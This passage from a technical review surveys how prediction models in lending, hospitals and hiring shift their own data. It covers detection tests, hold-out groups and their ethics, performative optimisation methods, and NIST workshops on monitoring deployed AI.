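Because the test averages all errors since the launch, it can be slow to detect a late change. If the error rate is 10 percent for the first 10,000 decisions and then jumps to 25 percent, the average takes another 10,000 decisions to reach 17.5 percent. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a false-alarm limit of δ, the average wait before the first false alarm is guaranteed only to be at least 1/δ cases. A lender that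 wants this average to be at least 10,000 decisions has to set δ to 1 in 10,000, which makes every test slower to detect a change.

"Harmful" here means harmful to the model's accuracy, which can rise while patients come to harm, as it did in the radiotherapy example.

### Before the borrowers have repaid

Both DDM and this test need outcomes, and loan outcomes can take years. Rajan and colleagues counted defaults within two years of a loan. A lender that used the same definition would use a new model for two years before it had any complete outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can use outcomes that arrive late, but its alarms are then late as well.

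*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), by a team at the bank J.P. Morgan, adapts the test to work without outcomes. The team trains a second model to estimate from a person's features how wrong the first model is likely to be. These estimates can be rough, as long as they mostly rank people correctly by error. Using old records with known outcomes, the team chooses a cut-off for the estimated error so that fewer than 20 percent of the cases above it had small actual errors. After launch, they track the share of cases above the cut-off.

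One set of tests used four datasets, including one of home-equity credit lines. The researchers trained each first model with most of one group left out, for example people above the median on some feature, then gradually put that group back. The method caught 83 percent of the harmful shifts, with a false-alarm rate of 11 percent. A simpler version that averaged the estimated errors caught 67 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 41 percent.

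The researchers ran a harder test on American census data. They trained the first model on 2014 data from one state to predict whether people earned over $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The method caught 48 percent of the harmful shifts with hardly any false alarms, while the simpler version caught 1 percent.

The first set of tests suits the method, because the mix of people changed and the second model could pick out those who were hard to predict. Many model-caused shifts lack one or both of these features. If a lender stops interviewing applicants and defaults double, but the same kinds of people keep applying, the estimated errors stay the same. Applicants who rearrange their savings and debts to raise their scores might lower the estimated error, if they move into a profile that used to be easy to predict. Amoukou and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms,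 assuming that the share of cases wrongly placed above the cut-off does not grow, but they have no similar guarantee that the method will catch a harmful shift.

### Predictions in a checkerboard pattern

CheckerBoard detection, the main contribution of Gower-Winter and colleagues, tests by experiment whether the model is causing the shift. It replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverses the pattern at regular intervals and checks whether the data change with it.

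A lender might split applicants by income. For the first 1,000 applications it approves everyone above the midpoint and refuses everyone below it, for the next 1,000 it does the opposite, and it keeps alternating through 100,000 applications. In each period of 1,000, the method compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 and calculates how much more or less common each kind of case has become. It sorts these changes into two groups, one for cases the alternating rule got right and one for cases it got wrong. It then uses a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, to check whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain.

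Suppose approving creditworthy low earners encourages more of them to apply. Their share of applications might rise by 4 percentage points in a period when the pattern is to approve them and fall by 4 points when it is to refuse them. If a recession also adds 1 point in every period, the changes are +5 and −3, and the difference is still 8 points. The recession's effect does not reverse direction every 1,000 applications, so the method can separate it from the effect of the decisions.

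Gower-Winter and colleagues simulated model-caused shift because they knew of no real dataset in which anyone had detected it. In their simulations, each prediction of a certain kind makes similar cases slightly more or less common, by an amount they call the strength. The table shows how often the method raised an alarm in two of these experiments, with 50 runs for each strength.

| Strength of the shift | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Only one class of cases responds |
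|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The method worked well on strong shifts, but at the weakest setting it raised no more alarms than when there was no shift. The share of runs with false alarms ranged from 0 to 20 percent across the experiments. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they had set the significance level at 1 percent for each of two classes, which should produce false alarms in about 2 percent of runs.

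They also added artificial shift to three real datasets. The method was almost perfect on 4,269 loan records at every strength of shift except the weakest, and it did equally well on water quality records. It failed completely on credit card transactions. Only 0.172 percent of these were fraudulent, so only about one in six samples of 100 transactions contains any fraud, which makes it nearly impossible to measure whether fraud is becoming more common.

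Longer periods, which give the data more time to respond, improved detection. But sudden outside shifts hide the pattern's effect if they happen more than once per period. A gradual outside shift can also cause the method to give a wrong result if a cluster of people drifts across the midpoint before the period ends.

A lender could apply the pattern to only some applicants and let its usual model decide on the rest. When the usual model guessed at random, the method still worked with that model deciding up to 75 percent of cases. With the threshold model, detection was already worse at 25 percent. The threshold model soon brought the data to a stable state, after which its predictions caused no further change. A lender that starts testing after that point may therefore detect no shift, even if its model has already greatly changed who applies.

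The method requires deliberately wrong decisions. The pattern approves each applicant in half of the periods and refuses the same applicant in the other half, so about half of its decisions are wrong. Over 100,000 applications, about 50,000 people would get a loan they can't repay or be refused one they could repay. By comparison, Monedo's experiment involved 1,967 approvals without a score. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that a new method will be needed where such errors are unethical or impractical.

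The method also needs to know which decisions were right, and in lending, selective labels would hide this for everyone the pattern refused.

### A readmission model and the doctors who use it

Hospitals can't give patients arbitrary predictions, but they often know which patients received treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. The doctor sees the prediction and either schedules a follow-up appointment after five days or discharges the patient without one.

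The usual measures of such a model are its positive predictive value and negative predictive value, the shares of its positive and negative predictions that turn out to be correct. Successful follow-up makes correct positive predictions look wrong, as treatment did in Ansari and colleagues' example of hospital alerts. Restricting the calculation to patients without follow-up does not solve the problem, because those are the patients doctors worry about least.

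For example, the model might flag 100 patients. Without follow-up, half would have a 70 percent chance of readmission and half a 50 percent chance, so the true positive predictive value is 60 percent. Doctors schedule follow-up for 40 of the 50 riskier patients and 10 of the others. The 50 patients left without follow-up include 10 with a 70 percent chance and 40 with a 50 percent chance, so 27 readmissions are expected among them. The positive predictive value therefore appears to be 54 percent, although the true value is still 60 percent.

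The hospital can correct this by giving more weight to the kinds of patients who rarely go without follow-up. Only one in five of the riskier patients went without it, so each one who did counts five times. Four in five of the other patients went without it, so each of those counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of readmissions is 7 × 5 + 20 × 1.25 = 60 out of a weighted total of 100 patients, which is the right answer.

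Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for raising an alarm. The first is met when the model's average predictive values fall below a set level. The second applies the same rule within groups chosen in advance, such as older patients. The third is met when the model becomes overconfident about any group, meaning that its predicted risks are more extreme than the true risks by more than a set margin. A hospital can check each criterion with ordinary records, in which doctors choose the treatment, or with data from patients whose follow-up it assigned at random with known probabilities.

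| Criterion | With ordinary records | With random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Needs a preliminary study of how doctors choose, records of everything that affects their choice, and some patients of every kind with and without follow-up | Needs some patients of every kind with and without follow-up |
| Predictive values by group | The same | The same |
| Overconfidence in any group | Needs records of everything that affects doctors' choices | No such assumptions |

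All six procedures use a cumulative sum. If the positive predictive value should be at least 60 percent, each flagged patient who is not readmitted adds 0.6 to the sum and each one who is readmitted subtracts 0.4. The sum stays near zero while 60 percent are readmitted. If only 40 percent are, it grows by an average of 0.2 per patient, and the procedure raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit.

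In twelve simulated settings, Feng and colleagues made the model less accurate from the 500th patient on. A naive procedure that ignored doctors' responses was sometimes the fastest to detect the change and sometimes among the slowest. It was fastest when risk rose for all patients, partly because treatment had already made the model look worse before anything went wrong. Of the procedures that corrected for treatment, those that checked for overconfidence consistently detected the change best. Random assignment helped only when the change affected patients with follow-up, who were less common in ordinary practice. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence with ordinary records would be a reasonable choice for this model.

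These procedures remove the effect of treatment so that a hospital can tell whether the predictions themselves have become worse. They do not measure how much the model has changed patients' outcomes, and they correct for only one kind of feedback. Feng and colleagues mention that a hospital may be more likely to readmit emergency patients because the model rated them high-risk, and weighting by treatment would not correct for that.

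### Monitoring only untreated patients

In an earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, some of the same researchers (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) tried a simpler approach. They monitor only patients who received no extra treatment, but compare patients with the same predicted risk. They show that this is valid if doctors' choices depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if doctors' unrecorded reasons bias the comparison by the same amount throughout.

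The method works less well when doctors trust the model too much. In one simulation, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent, so very few high-risk patients remained to monitor. When the model became less accurate mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with more sceptical doctors.

Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large shift, the typical alarm came 80 patients later if the model kept retraining. After a small shift, the procedure raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because the model had often adapted first. That is fine if only accuracy matters, but the hospital would then have no alarm prompting it to investigate why the data had changed.

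Feng and colleagues also tested the method on a model that predicted nausea after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. Monitoring began in December 2019. The method raised an alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May. Feng and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and infection had affected patients' health. The model could not have caused the shift, because no doctor had ever used it. If doctors had been using it, the alarm alone would not have shown whether the model was the cause.

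### What retraining learns from treated patients

The most direct way to measure a model's effect is to keep a hold-out group of people whose cases staff handle without the model. Comparing this group with everyone else separates the model's effect from outside shift, as in a randomised experiment. The hold-out group also provides retraining data that the model has not affected.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) explains what goes wrong when a model is retrained on outcomes that its own predictions have changed. In one example, a model finds that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. If the risk is 30 percent on the drug and 10 percent off it, and doctors stop it for 80 percent of the patients taking it, only 14 percent of these patients will have an emergency admission. A new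 model trained on their original prescriptions and their later admissions will estimate that the drug adds 4 points of risk instead of 20. If doctors then rely on the new model, they will leave more patients on the drug.

Repeated retraining may eventually produce a stable model, but stability is not necessarily good for patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50 percent untreated and 10 percent treated. A stable model might put the risk at 30 percent, which would lead doctors to treat the patient less intensively than the 50 percent untreated risk calls for.

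Liley and colleagues also found that a better training method can produce a model that performs worse in use than the one it replaces, because the earlier model's effects have distorted the comparison. A hospital might therefore reject a real improvement.

### How many people to hold out

A hold-out group that is too small produces an inaccurate model for everyone else, and one that is too large deprives many people of a useful model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total harm as

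$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N - n)$$

where N is the number of people, n of whom are in the hold-out group, k₁ is the average harm to someone without the model, and k₂(n) is the average harm to someone with a model trained on n people.

Take a disease that affects 2.4 percent of patients if doctors have no model and 2 percent if they have a perfect one. Let a model trained on n people add 2/n to the second figure. For 400,000 patients the expected totals are:

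| Size of hold-out group | Cases in the group | Cases among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 8,778 | 8,802 |
| 10,000 | 240 | 7,878 | 8,118 |
| 14,000 | 336 | 7,775 | 8,111 |
| 100,000 | 2,400 | 6,006 | 8,406 |

The best group size is about 14,000, or 3.5 percent of patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because a group that is much too small does more damage than one that is much too large.

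If the model's error falls in proportion to 1/n, as it does here, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. This favours large health systems, which can hold out a smaller share of their patients. A single hospital with 4,000 patients would need to hold out about 1,400 of them, or 35 percent.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies per score. Two ways of estimating the best size for the holdout set gave 10,271 and 13,313 women, with almost the same expected number of cases (8,172 and 8,164). They did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic records to estimate how accuracy improves with more training data.

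Their figures can also be used to estimate the harm from having a hold-out group. They give two slightly different estimates of the risk without the score. Depending on which is right, the score would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 cases over five years, and holding out 10,271 women would lead to about 17 to 32 cases that the score could have prevented.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, if the true risks keep drifting and a more accurate score prevents more cases, the avoidable harm grows at least in proportion to the population when a hospital either never updates its score or retrains it on treated patients. With a hold-out group and frequent updates, the harm can grow as slowly as the population to the power of two thirds, so eight times as many patients would suffer only four times the avoidable harm.

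A group large enough for retraining may be barely large enough to measure the model's effect. In the example above, 10,000 people would have about 240 cases without the model and 202 with it. Chance typically moves the count by about 15, so the hospital would usually but not always detect the difference.

The hold-out group must also be free of the model's influence. Doctors who have used a score for years may have learned what raises or lowers it, and may let that guide how they treat patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to the hold-out group, but this doesn't help if those doctors used the score in earlier years.

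### Who goes without the model

The ethical objection is that a hospital withholds something useful from patients to learn from them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that this seems "ethically tenuous" but argue that refusing can be worse, because without a hold-out group the score becomes inaccurate for everyone, including the patients who would have been in the group. Using a hold-out group limits the harm to a small number of people.

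They also point out that going without a score matters less for some conditions, such as tooth decay or a minor infection that doctors usually recognise anyway. If a hospital decides that every patient must have a score, they accept that decision but say the score will then be less accurate for everyone.

Their argument holds only if there is no other way to get clean data. They reject the obvious substitute, patients who received a score but no treatment, because the records may not show why doctors left them untreated. Feng and colleagues use such patients for monitoring, assuming that the records are good enough or that the bias is constant. A hospital with unusually complete records might therefore avoid a hold-out group, but it could not confirm from the records alone that nothing was missing.

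The argument also concerns total harm, not who suffers it. A woman in the hold-out group this year faces a higher risk of pre-eclampsia so that women in later years can have a better score. Random selection makes this burden fairer because every woman has the same chance of being in the group, about 2.6 percent in this example. Medical researchers normally also ask for consent before withholding a useful treatment, and the case for hold-out groups would be stronger if hospitals did the same. But women who agree to go without a score may differ from those who refuse, so a model trained only on volunteers could be wrong about everyone else.

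## Tests of models built to expect a response

A hold-out group leaves some people without a useful model so that others can learn what effect the model has. A lender might avoid this by working out before launch how applicants will respond to a model, and choosing the model accordingly. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort such methods by how much the builder must know about the response. If a lender could simulate applicants accurately, it could do all its retraining on simulated applicants. Few lenders know enough to do this, so most methods need either several launches or assumptions about what a model can change.

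### Estimating the response, then optimising

In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) propose a procedure in which a lender launches several randomly chosen models and records the data that follow each one. The lender then fits a formula for how the data depend on the model in use, and calculates which model would have the lowest induced risk if the formula were right. This calculation requires no further launches.

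In the earlier lending example, forecasts of 10 and 30 percent would lead to default rates of 22.5 and 27.5 percent. A straight line through these two points gives a default rate of 20 percent plus a quarter of the forecast. The lender can then calculate that a forecast of 15 percent has the lowest error.

The formula will usually be somewhat wrong. Suppose that small extra charges hardly affect borrowers' ability to repay but large ones greatly reduce it, so that the true default rate is 0.20 + 0.625f². The same two launches then give default rates of 20.6 and 25.6 percent, and the lender again fits a straight line to them.

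| How the lender chooses its forecast | Forecast | Error after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Training on old records | 20.0% | 0.1750 |
| Retraining until the model is stable | 23.4% | 0.1794 |
| Optimising with the straight line | 11.3% | 0.1738 |
| Optimising with the true curve | 14.9% | 0.1723 |

The straight line is wrong, but it still gives a better forecast than training on old records or retraining. Lin and Zrnic proved a general limit on how much the error can exceed the lowest possible:

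$$\text{excess error} \le 2\,(\text{misspecification error} + \text{statistical error})$$

The statistical error comes from limited data, and in a broad class of problems four times as much data roughly halves it. The misspecification error comes from choosing the wrong kind of formula, such as a straight line when the true relationship is a curve. The lender cannot reduce this error by trying more forecasts to collect more data.

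Methods that search for the best model without a formula for how it changes the data avoid misspecification, but they need a lot of data. For one such method, the upper bound on excess error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of parameters in the model. With ten parameters, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data.

The formula's guarantee is still loose. If 5 percent of applicants respond in ways the formula leaves out, and no single penalty exceeds 1, the guarantee allows an excess error of up to 0.20 even with unlimited data.

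Lin and Zrnic tested the procedure on simulated applicants who change their features to raise their scores. They fitted a formula in which the cost of a change grows with the square of its size. When the applicants' costs followed this formula, the excess error soon approached zero. When the costs grew with the power 2.5 or 3 instead, the excess error levelled off above zero. They conclude that a wrong formula can be far better than none, as long as it is not too wrong.

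A lender can also get a badly wrong formula by mistaking outside shift for a response. In the earlier example where rents rose between two launches, the lender overestimated the response threefold, so the formula would give a forecast of zero. With rents still high, that forecast has an error of 0.225, while returning to 20 percent would have given 0.205. Switching between the two forecasts at random over the same months would have prevented the mistake, because the rise in rents would have affected both.

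Lin and Zrnic warn that a simple formula may fit some demographic groups poorly, and that real data take time to shift after a model is launched. A lender that measures the response too early will underestimate it.

### Learning from past predictions

Many lenders have records of past predictions and the outcomes that followed. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) asked when such records are enough to learn how predictions affect outcomes, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. They trained a second model to predict each person's outcome from their features and the prediction they received. A lender can then put a new model's predictions into this second model to estimate the outcomes before launching it.

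Learning from past records how predictions affect outcomes usually fails if the old predictions followed from the features by a fixed rule. Suppose each borrower's chance of default is a base risk plus a quarter of the lender's prediction, and the old model predicted exactly the base risk. A borrower with a base risk of 20 percent then had a 25 percent chance of defaulting. The default rate in the records is always 1.25 times the prediction, so a second model that attributes all of the risk to the prediction fits perfectly.

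The lender now considers a new model that would predict 10 percent for this borrower. The second model estimates that the default rate would be 12.5 percent, but the true rate would be 22.5 percent. A model that ignored past predictions would have given a much closer estimate of 25 percent. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found in simulations that adding past predictions to the inputs made the estimates worse under a fixed rule.

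The paper identifies three conditions under which the method works. One is that the old predictions were partly random, so that people with the same features received different predictions. A little randomness was enough in the paper's simulations. But random predictions would mean random interest rates, which, according to the paper, regulation currently prevents.

The method can also work if the old model was more complex than the true relationship between features and outcomes. If risk rises in a straight line with debt but the old predictions followed a curve, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. The lender has to know that the true relationship is a straight line, and cannot confirm this from the records alone.

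The last condition is that predictions came in a few categories. If the interest rate jumps at a cut-off between categories while the underlying risk rises smoothly, a jump in defaults there must come from the interest rate. The evaluation of Wisconsin's dropout warnings used the same reasoning. To draw conclusions about people far from the cut-off, the lender must also assume that the effect of a prediction doesn't depend on a person's features.

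Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three conditions on American census records, usually for 200,000 people, after adding an invented effect of predictions to the data. Under each condition, the second model was as accurate as one trained directly on data from the new deployment.

The method assumes that a model's predictions change outcomes but not features, and that the prediction for one person does not affect anyone else. It therefore suits loan pricing, but not cases where applicants rearrange their finances to get a better score. It also needs a record of every prediction, which public datasets seldom include. A lender can keep this record at little expense, but can't use the method later if it deletes its old predictions.

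### Reversing the shift

*Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025) describes GDAN, a system meant to keep the original model useful by undoing the shift in the data. GDAN learns from records collected before the model's launch and after the first shift.

In GDAN, one neural network turns each record into a list of numbers. A second network is trained to predict from this list which period the record came from. Training adjusts the first network until the second predicts badly, while keeping the information in the list that is needed to predict the outcome. A third network, the generator, uses the list to build a record like those from before the launch. The original model can then score this reconstructed record, or GDAN's classifier can predict the outcome from the list.

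Makowski and colleagues knew of no public dataset with a known model-caused shift, so they shifted some of the features in real credit records over ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. In the first three columns of figures, the features always moved in the same direction. In the last column, the direction changed as the model driving the shift was retrained.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 10, changing direction |
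|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5 | 67.9 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| Original model on reconstructed records | 72.7 | 71.8 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| GDAN's own classifier | 76.0 | 71.9 | 56.8 | 51.6 |
| Model retrained every round | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 72.3 |

Reconstructing the records helped the original model in every round. GDAN's own classifier began well ahead but finished behind the original model. Its early lead probably came mostly from being a neural network, while the others are simpler logistic regressions, and not from resisting the shift. It was also more than three percentage points ahead of them in a check where the data shifted only once.

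By round 10, retraining worked best, but every outcome was available for retraining immediately. A lender that waits two years to count defaults would have to retrain on much older data, and reconstruction could be useful in the meantime.

GDAN needs a lot of data and may be hard to tune. With training sets of 5,000 or 10,000 records, its classifier started at only 61 to 62 percent. In a second simulation, of spammers adapting to a filter, the original model did worse on reconstructed records after GDAN trained on 40,000 records than after it trained on 20,000.

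### Retraining more slowly

Makowski and colleagues suggest retraining less often when outcomes arrive late, because each new model can push the data in a new direction and GDAN copes better with a steady shift. In theoretical work, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare launching an update after every new record with collecting many records before each launch. Frequent launches work well when people respond weakly to the model, but less frequent launches converge faster when people respond strongly.

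Waiting between launches reduces their number but uses more data. If the number of records collected before each launch grows with the square of the launch number, cutting the squared distance from the stable model by a factor of 100 takes about 1,000 times as many records. Launching an update after every record takes about 100 times as many for the same reduction.

A lender or hospital can also retrain on schedule but limit how much each new model differs from the last, which Fybish and Susnjak call regularised retraining. In the earlier readmission example, ordinary retraining made the forecasts swing more and more widely. If the hospital starts at 50 percent but each time moves only halfway to the forecast ordinary retraining would give, its next three forecasts are 40, 41 and 40.9 percent.

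This requires no knowledge of how people respond, but it leads to the same stable model. The lender whose forecasts settle at 26.7 percent would reach that forecast more slowly and end with the same defaults.

### Features that people can raise only by improving

Another approach uses only features that themselves affect the outcome. If paying bills on time makes people more reliable borrowers, a score that rewards it gives them a reason to improve. The chance of repayment for each combination of features stays the same even if many people change their features, so a sufficiently flexible model remains the best without retraining.

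A score based on net worth, for instance, would have given the applicant no points for using savings to pay off debt. To raise that score, the applicant would have to save money or pay off debt out of income. However, it would also treat someone with emergency savings the same as someone with the same net worth and no savings.

To use this approach, a lender must know which features affect repayment and which are only correlated with it, and must give up useful information. In the Kenyan research, dropping the behaviours that were easiest to change worked less well than giving them a suitable weight.

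Fybish and Susnjak add that the argument holds only if the model affects outcomes solely by changing people's features. Charging higher interest to borrowers who are predicted to be riskier breaks this condition.

### Trials outside simulation

The Kenya trial of the strategy-robust rule is the clearest test of any of these methods on people who were responding to a model, although the participants had only a few dollars at stake. Like Lin and Zrnic's procedure, the method first estimates how people will respond and then chooses the best rule given that response.

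The Wisconsin researchers came close to testing the approach of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues when they checked whether past risk scores helped predict graduation. They found no clear effect, which could mean that the scores had little effect or that the method missed it.

None of the work discussed here tests GDAN or regularised retraining in a comparable way. Fybish and Susnjak say that many of the algorithms they reviewed had been tried only in theory or on synthetic data. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also uses simulated data, to test how reliable confidence intervals are when the response formula is wrong. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) uses an invented loan market in which higher interest rates drive away the safer borrowers.

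A bank may well have privately tested models built to expect a response. Without published results, other lenders can't know how often a formula that predicts borrowers' responses well in simulation is accurate enough for real borrowers.

### Correct for the response, or make use of it?

A lender that knew exactly how borrowers would respond would still have to decide how to use that knowledge. Fybish and Susnjak summarise two positions that Donal Khosrowi describes in *Managing Performative Models* (2023). On the mitigation view, modellers should predict the response and adjust the model to counteract it. On the appraisal view, a model's influence can be good, and modellers should consider its effects when judging the model.

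Khosrowi finds both mitigation and appraisal unsatisfactory. Mitigation can prevent benefits, such as a school helping a pupil because of a warning. Appraisal can let modellers' values shape a model so much that its predictions lose credibility.

*Performative Paternalism* describes a stronger objection to deliberate influence. Critics argue that influence "is never a legitimate purpose for a model", and that scientists who choose a forecast for its effects impose their own values while appearing only to follow the science. Policymakers and the public then lose the chance to make the value judgment themselves.

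The objection is strong when people rely on a forecast to make up their own minds, but weaker when an institution acts on its own predictions, because a lender that sets interest rates influences borrowers whether it means to or not. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* argues on similar grounds against pursuing accuracy alone, since institutions make these predictions to support decisions. But it also objects to judging predictions only by how desirable their consequences are.

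In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that the same prediction can have a large effect or none, depending on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it and how relevant it is to them. A bank's forecast of loan defaults may therefore need different treatment from a published economic forecast. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) say that such effects create new responsibilities for developers, the organisations that use their systems, and regulators.

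In lending, keeping forecasts separate from decisions resolves part of the dispute. A lender can estimate the default rate at 5, 10 and 15 percent interest as accurately as possible, then choose a rate and defend that choice openly. It does not need to publish a forecast it knows to be false. This separation works less well for a public forecast, because the act of publishing it influences people.

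### When lower error means larger side effects

A lender that minimises induced risk allows for the response but aims only for accuracy. This isn't neutral, because it gives the lender a reason to make outcomes easier to predict. In one test on credit records with a strong simulated response, *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 100 percent. The model achieved this by learning to predict an outcome that the simulated response was certain to produce.

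*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) works out the side effects for a single forecast of a yes-or-no outcome. In its model of a self-fulfilling forecast, the probability of a "yes" is a weighted average of the forecast and what the probability would have been anyway. The table applies the paper's formulas to two groups of borrowers, with a weight of 0.3 on the forecast.

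| Default rate without the model | Ordinary forecast | Resulting default rate | Forecast with the lowest error | Resulting default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 85% | 74.5% |

The lowest-error forecasts are wrong by more than 10 percentage points. They help the safer group, harm the riskier one and widen the gap between them from 40 to 49 points, but reduce the mean squared error only from 0.210 to 0.201. If the forecast had a weight of half or more, the lowest-error forecast would be 0 percent for the safer group and 100 percent for the riskier one.

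When forecasts are self-defeating, a forecast that ignores the response changes the outcome more than one that expects it. Suppose road A would be the emptier of two roads 70 percent of the time without a forecast, and drivers respond to forecasts with the same strength of 0.3. An ordinary forecast, which ignores the response, reduces that 70 percent to 58 percent, while the lowest-error forecast reduces it to about 61 percent.

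The result for self-fulfilling forecasts also depends on the assumption that an accurate forecast does no harm. In the earlier lending example, any forecast above zero raised defaults. Retraining increased the default rate from 20 to 26.7 percent, while minimising induced risk, which gives the lowest-error forecast, increased it only to 23.75 percent. Tsoy and colleagues' finding is therefore a good reason to calculate the effect on outcomes before launch, but not a general argument for ignoring the response.

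### Matching the response to the risk

Fybish and Susnjak offer a matrix to help organisations decide how much intervention a model needs. Its two dimensions are strength, which is how much the model changes its own data, and impact, which is how serious the consequences of that change are. A hurricane forecast is important but has low impact in this sense, because it does not change the hurricane.

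| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength | Earthquake aftershocks: monitor | Shop stock levels: monitor | One-off exploit of a market: human governance |
| Medium strength | Music recommendations: automated methods | Shopping recommendations: no zone stated | Bail decisions: human governance |
| High strength | Computer game characters: automated methods | Surge pricing: no zone stated | Credit scoring: human governance |

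Monitoring here means watching for shifts in the data that have outside causes. Automated methods include retraining and searching for the optimal model. Where impact is high, Fybish and Susnjak advise against leaving a model to retrain automatically and recommend redesigning it to avoid harm. They don't assign the two middle cells to a zone, but their examples for both use automated methods.

They place credit scoring in the cell for high strength and high impact, and say the lender should design the model to support borrowers' financial health. For the lender whose forecasts raise defaults from 20 to 26.7 percent, stopping automatic retraining would prevent only 1.7 points of the 6.7-point increase, because the first launch alone raises defaults to 25 percent. To prevent more, the lender would have to change how it sets interest rates, for example by capping the extra charge for risk.

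The matrix has no hiring example. A model that ranks applicants for programming jobs, with recruiters making the final choice, would probably have a medium-strength effect on its own data, because experiments found that AI assessment deters a few percent of applicants and makes others describe themselves as more analytical. The employer also never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

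The model's impact is harder to classify. If one employer uses it and rejected applicants can easily find similar work, the impact might be medium, and the matrix has no clear instruction for that case. If most local employers use it, the impact is high and the closest example is bail, where a judge also makes the final decision. For bail, Fybish and Susnjak suggest deliberately sampling under-represented groups so that retraining does not entrench bias. An employer could do something similar with the uncertainty bonus that Li and colleagues tested on job applications.

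Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that placing a model in the matrix is subjective and that organisations still need practical tools for doing it. The largest difficulty is that the strength of a model's influence is often unknown before launch. A lender that wrongly assumes its model has little influence would put it in the low-strength row. If the lender also judged the impact to be medium, it would follow the matrix and watch only for outside shift.

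## Surveys and rules: who checks for model-caused shift

Chen and colleagues warned of what can happen when organisations are unaware of model-caused shift, but their work was mostly theoretical and did not measure how many organisations are unaware of it. A survey could find out by asking lenders, employers and hospitals how they worked out the cause of the last large change in their data. Asking only whether they monitor for drift would not be enough, because a lender could calculate its population stability index every month without considering that its own model might be changing its applicants.

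### Three workshops on monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports what people told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at three workshops in April and May 2025 and what NIST staff found in 87 papers. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting of NIST's AI Consortium. At the larger meeting, where people could choose more than one role, about 84 called themselves academic researchers and about 42 called themselves deployers or distribution platforms.

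NIST staff asked open questions, such as what organisations monitor now and what prevents them from monitoring more, then sorted the answers by theme. This is a good way to find out what problems exist, but not how common they are. The report gives no figures for how many organisations monitor their models after launch, or how many compare predictions with outcomes. It focuses on generative AI, which produces text, images and similar material, although Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning.

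Participants described difficulties at every stage of monitoring. They were unsure what to measure, how large a deviation should prompt action and what to do after an alarm. They also found drift hard to detect. According to one of the reviewed papers, the correct outcomes are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Lenders face this delay too, as they may count loan defaults only after two years. Organisations also had trouble paying for monitoring and finding qualified people to do it.

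Workshop participants were not asked to separate model-caused shift from outside shift. One participant came close by asking how "a tighter loop between monitoring and interventions" affects the monitoring of drift. A hospital has this problem when its doctors treat the patients its model flags. Another participant wanted to know how to document how users change their behaviour because of these systems. So at least some practitioners have noticed the problem, but the report contains no method for solving it.

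Rao and colleagues also list "insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops" among the gaps in monitoring. Most of the examples concern other matters, such as using customers' comments to improve a model or comparing tests before release with results afterwards, so the item supports the warning by Chen and colleagues less directly than its wording suggests.

### Unaware, or aware and not checking

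Without a count of how many organisations are unaware of model-caused shift, the claim that many are rests on indirect evidence. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset in which anyone had detected it. Wisconsin did not systematically record what schools did with its dropout warnings, and the healthcare organisation that Kopanitsa studied had records of clinicians' responses for only two of its four models. These cases show that the records needed to check for the shift are often missing, but they don't show what the people in charge knew.

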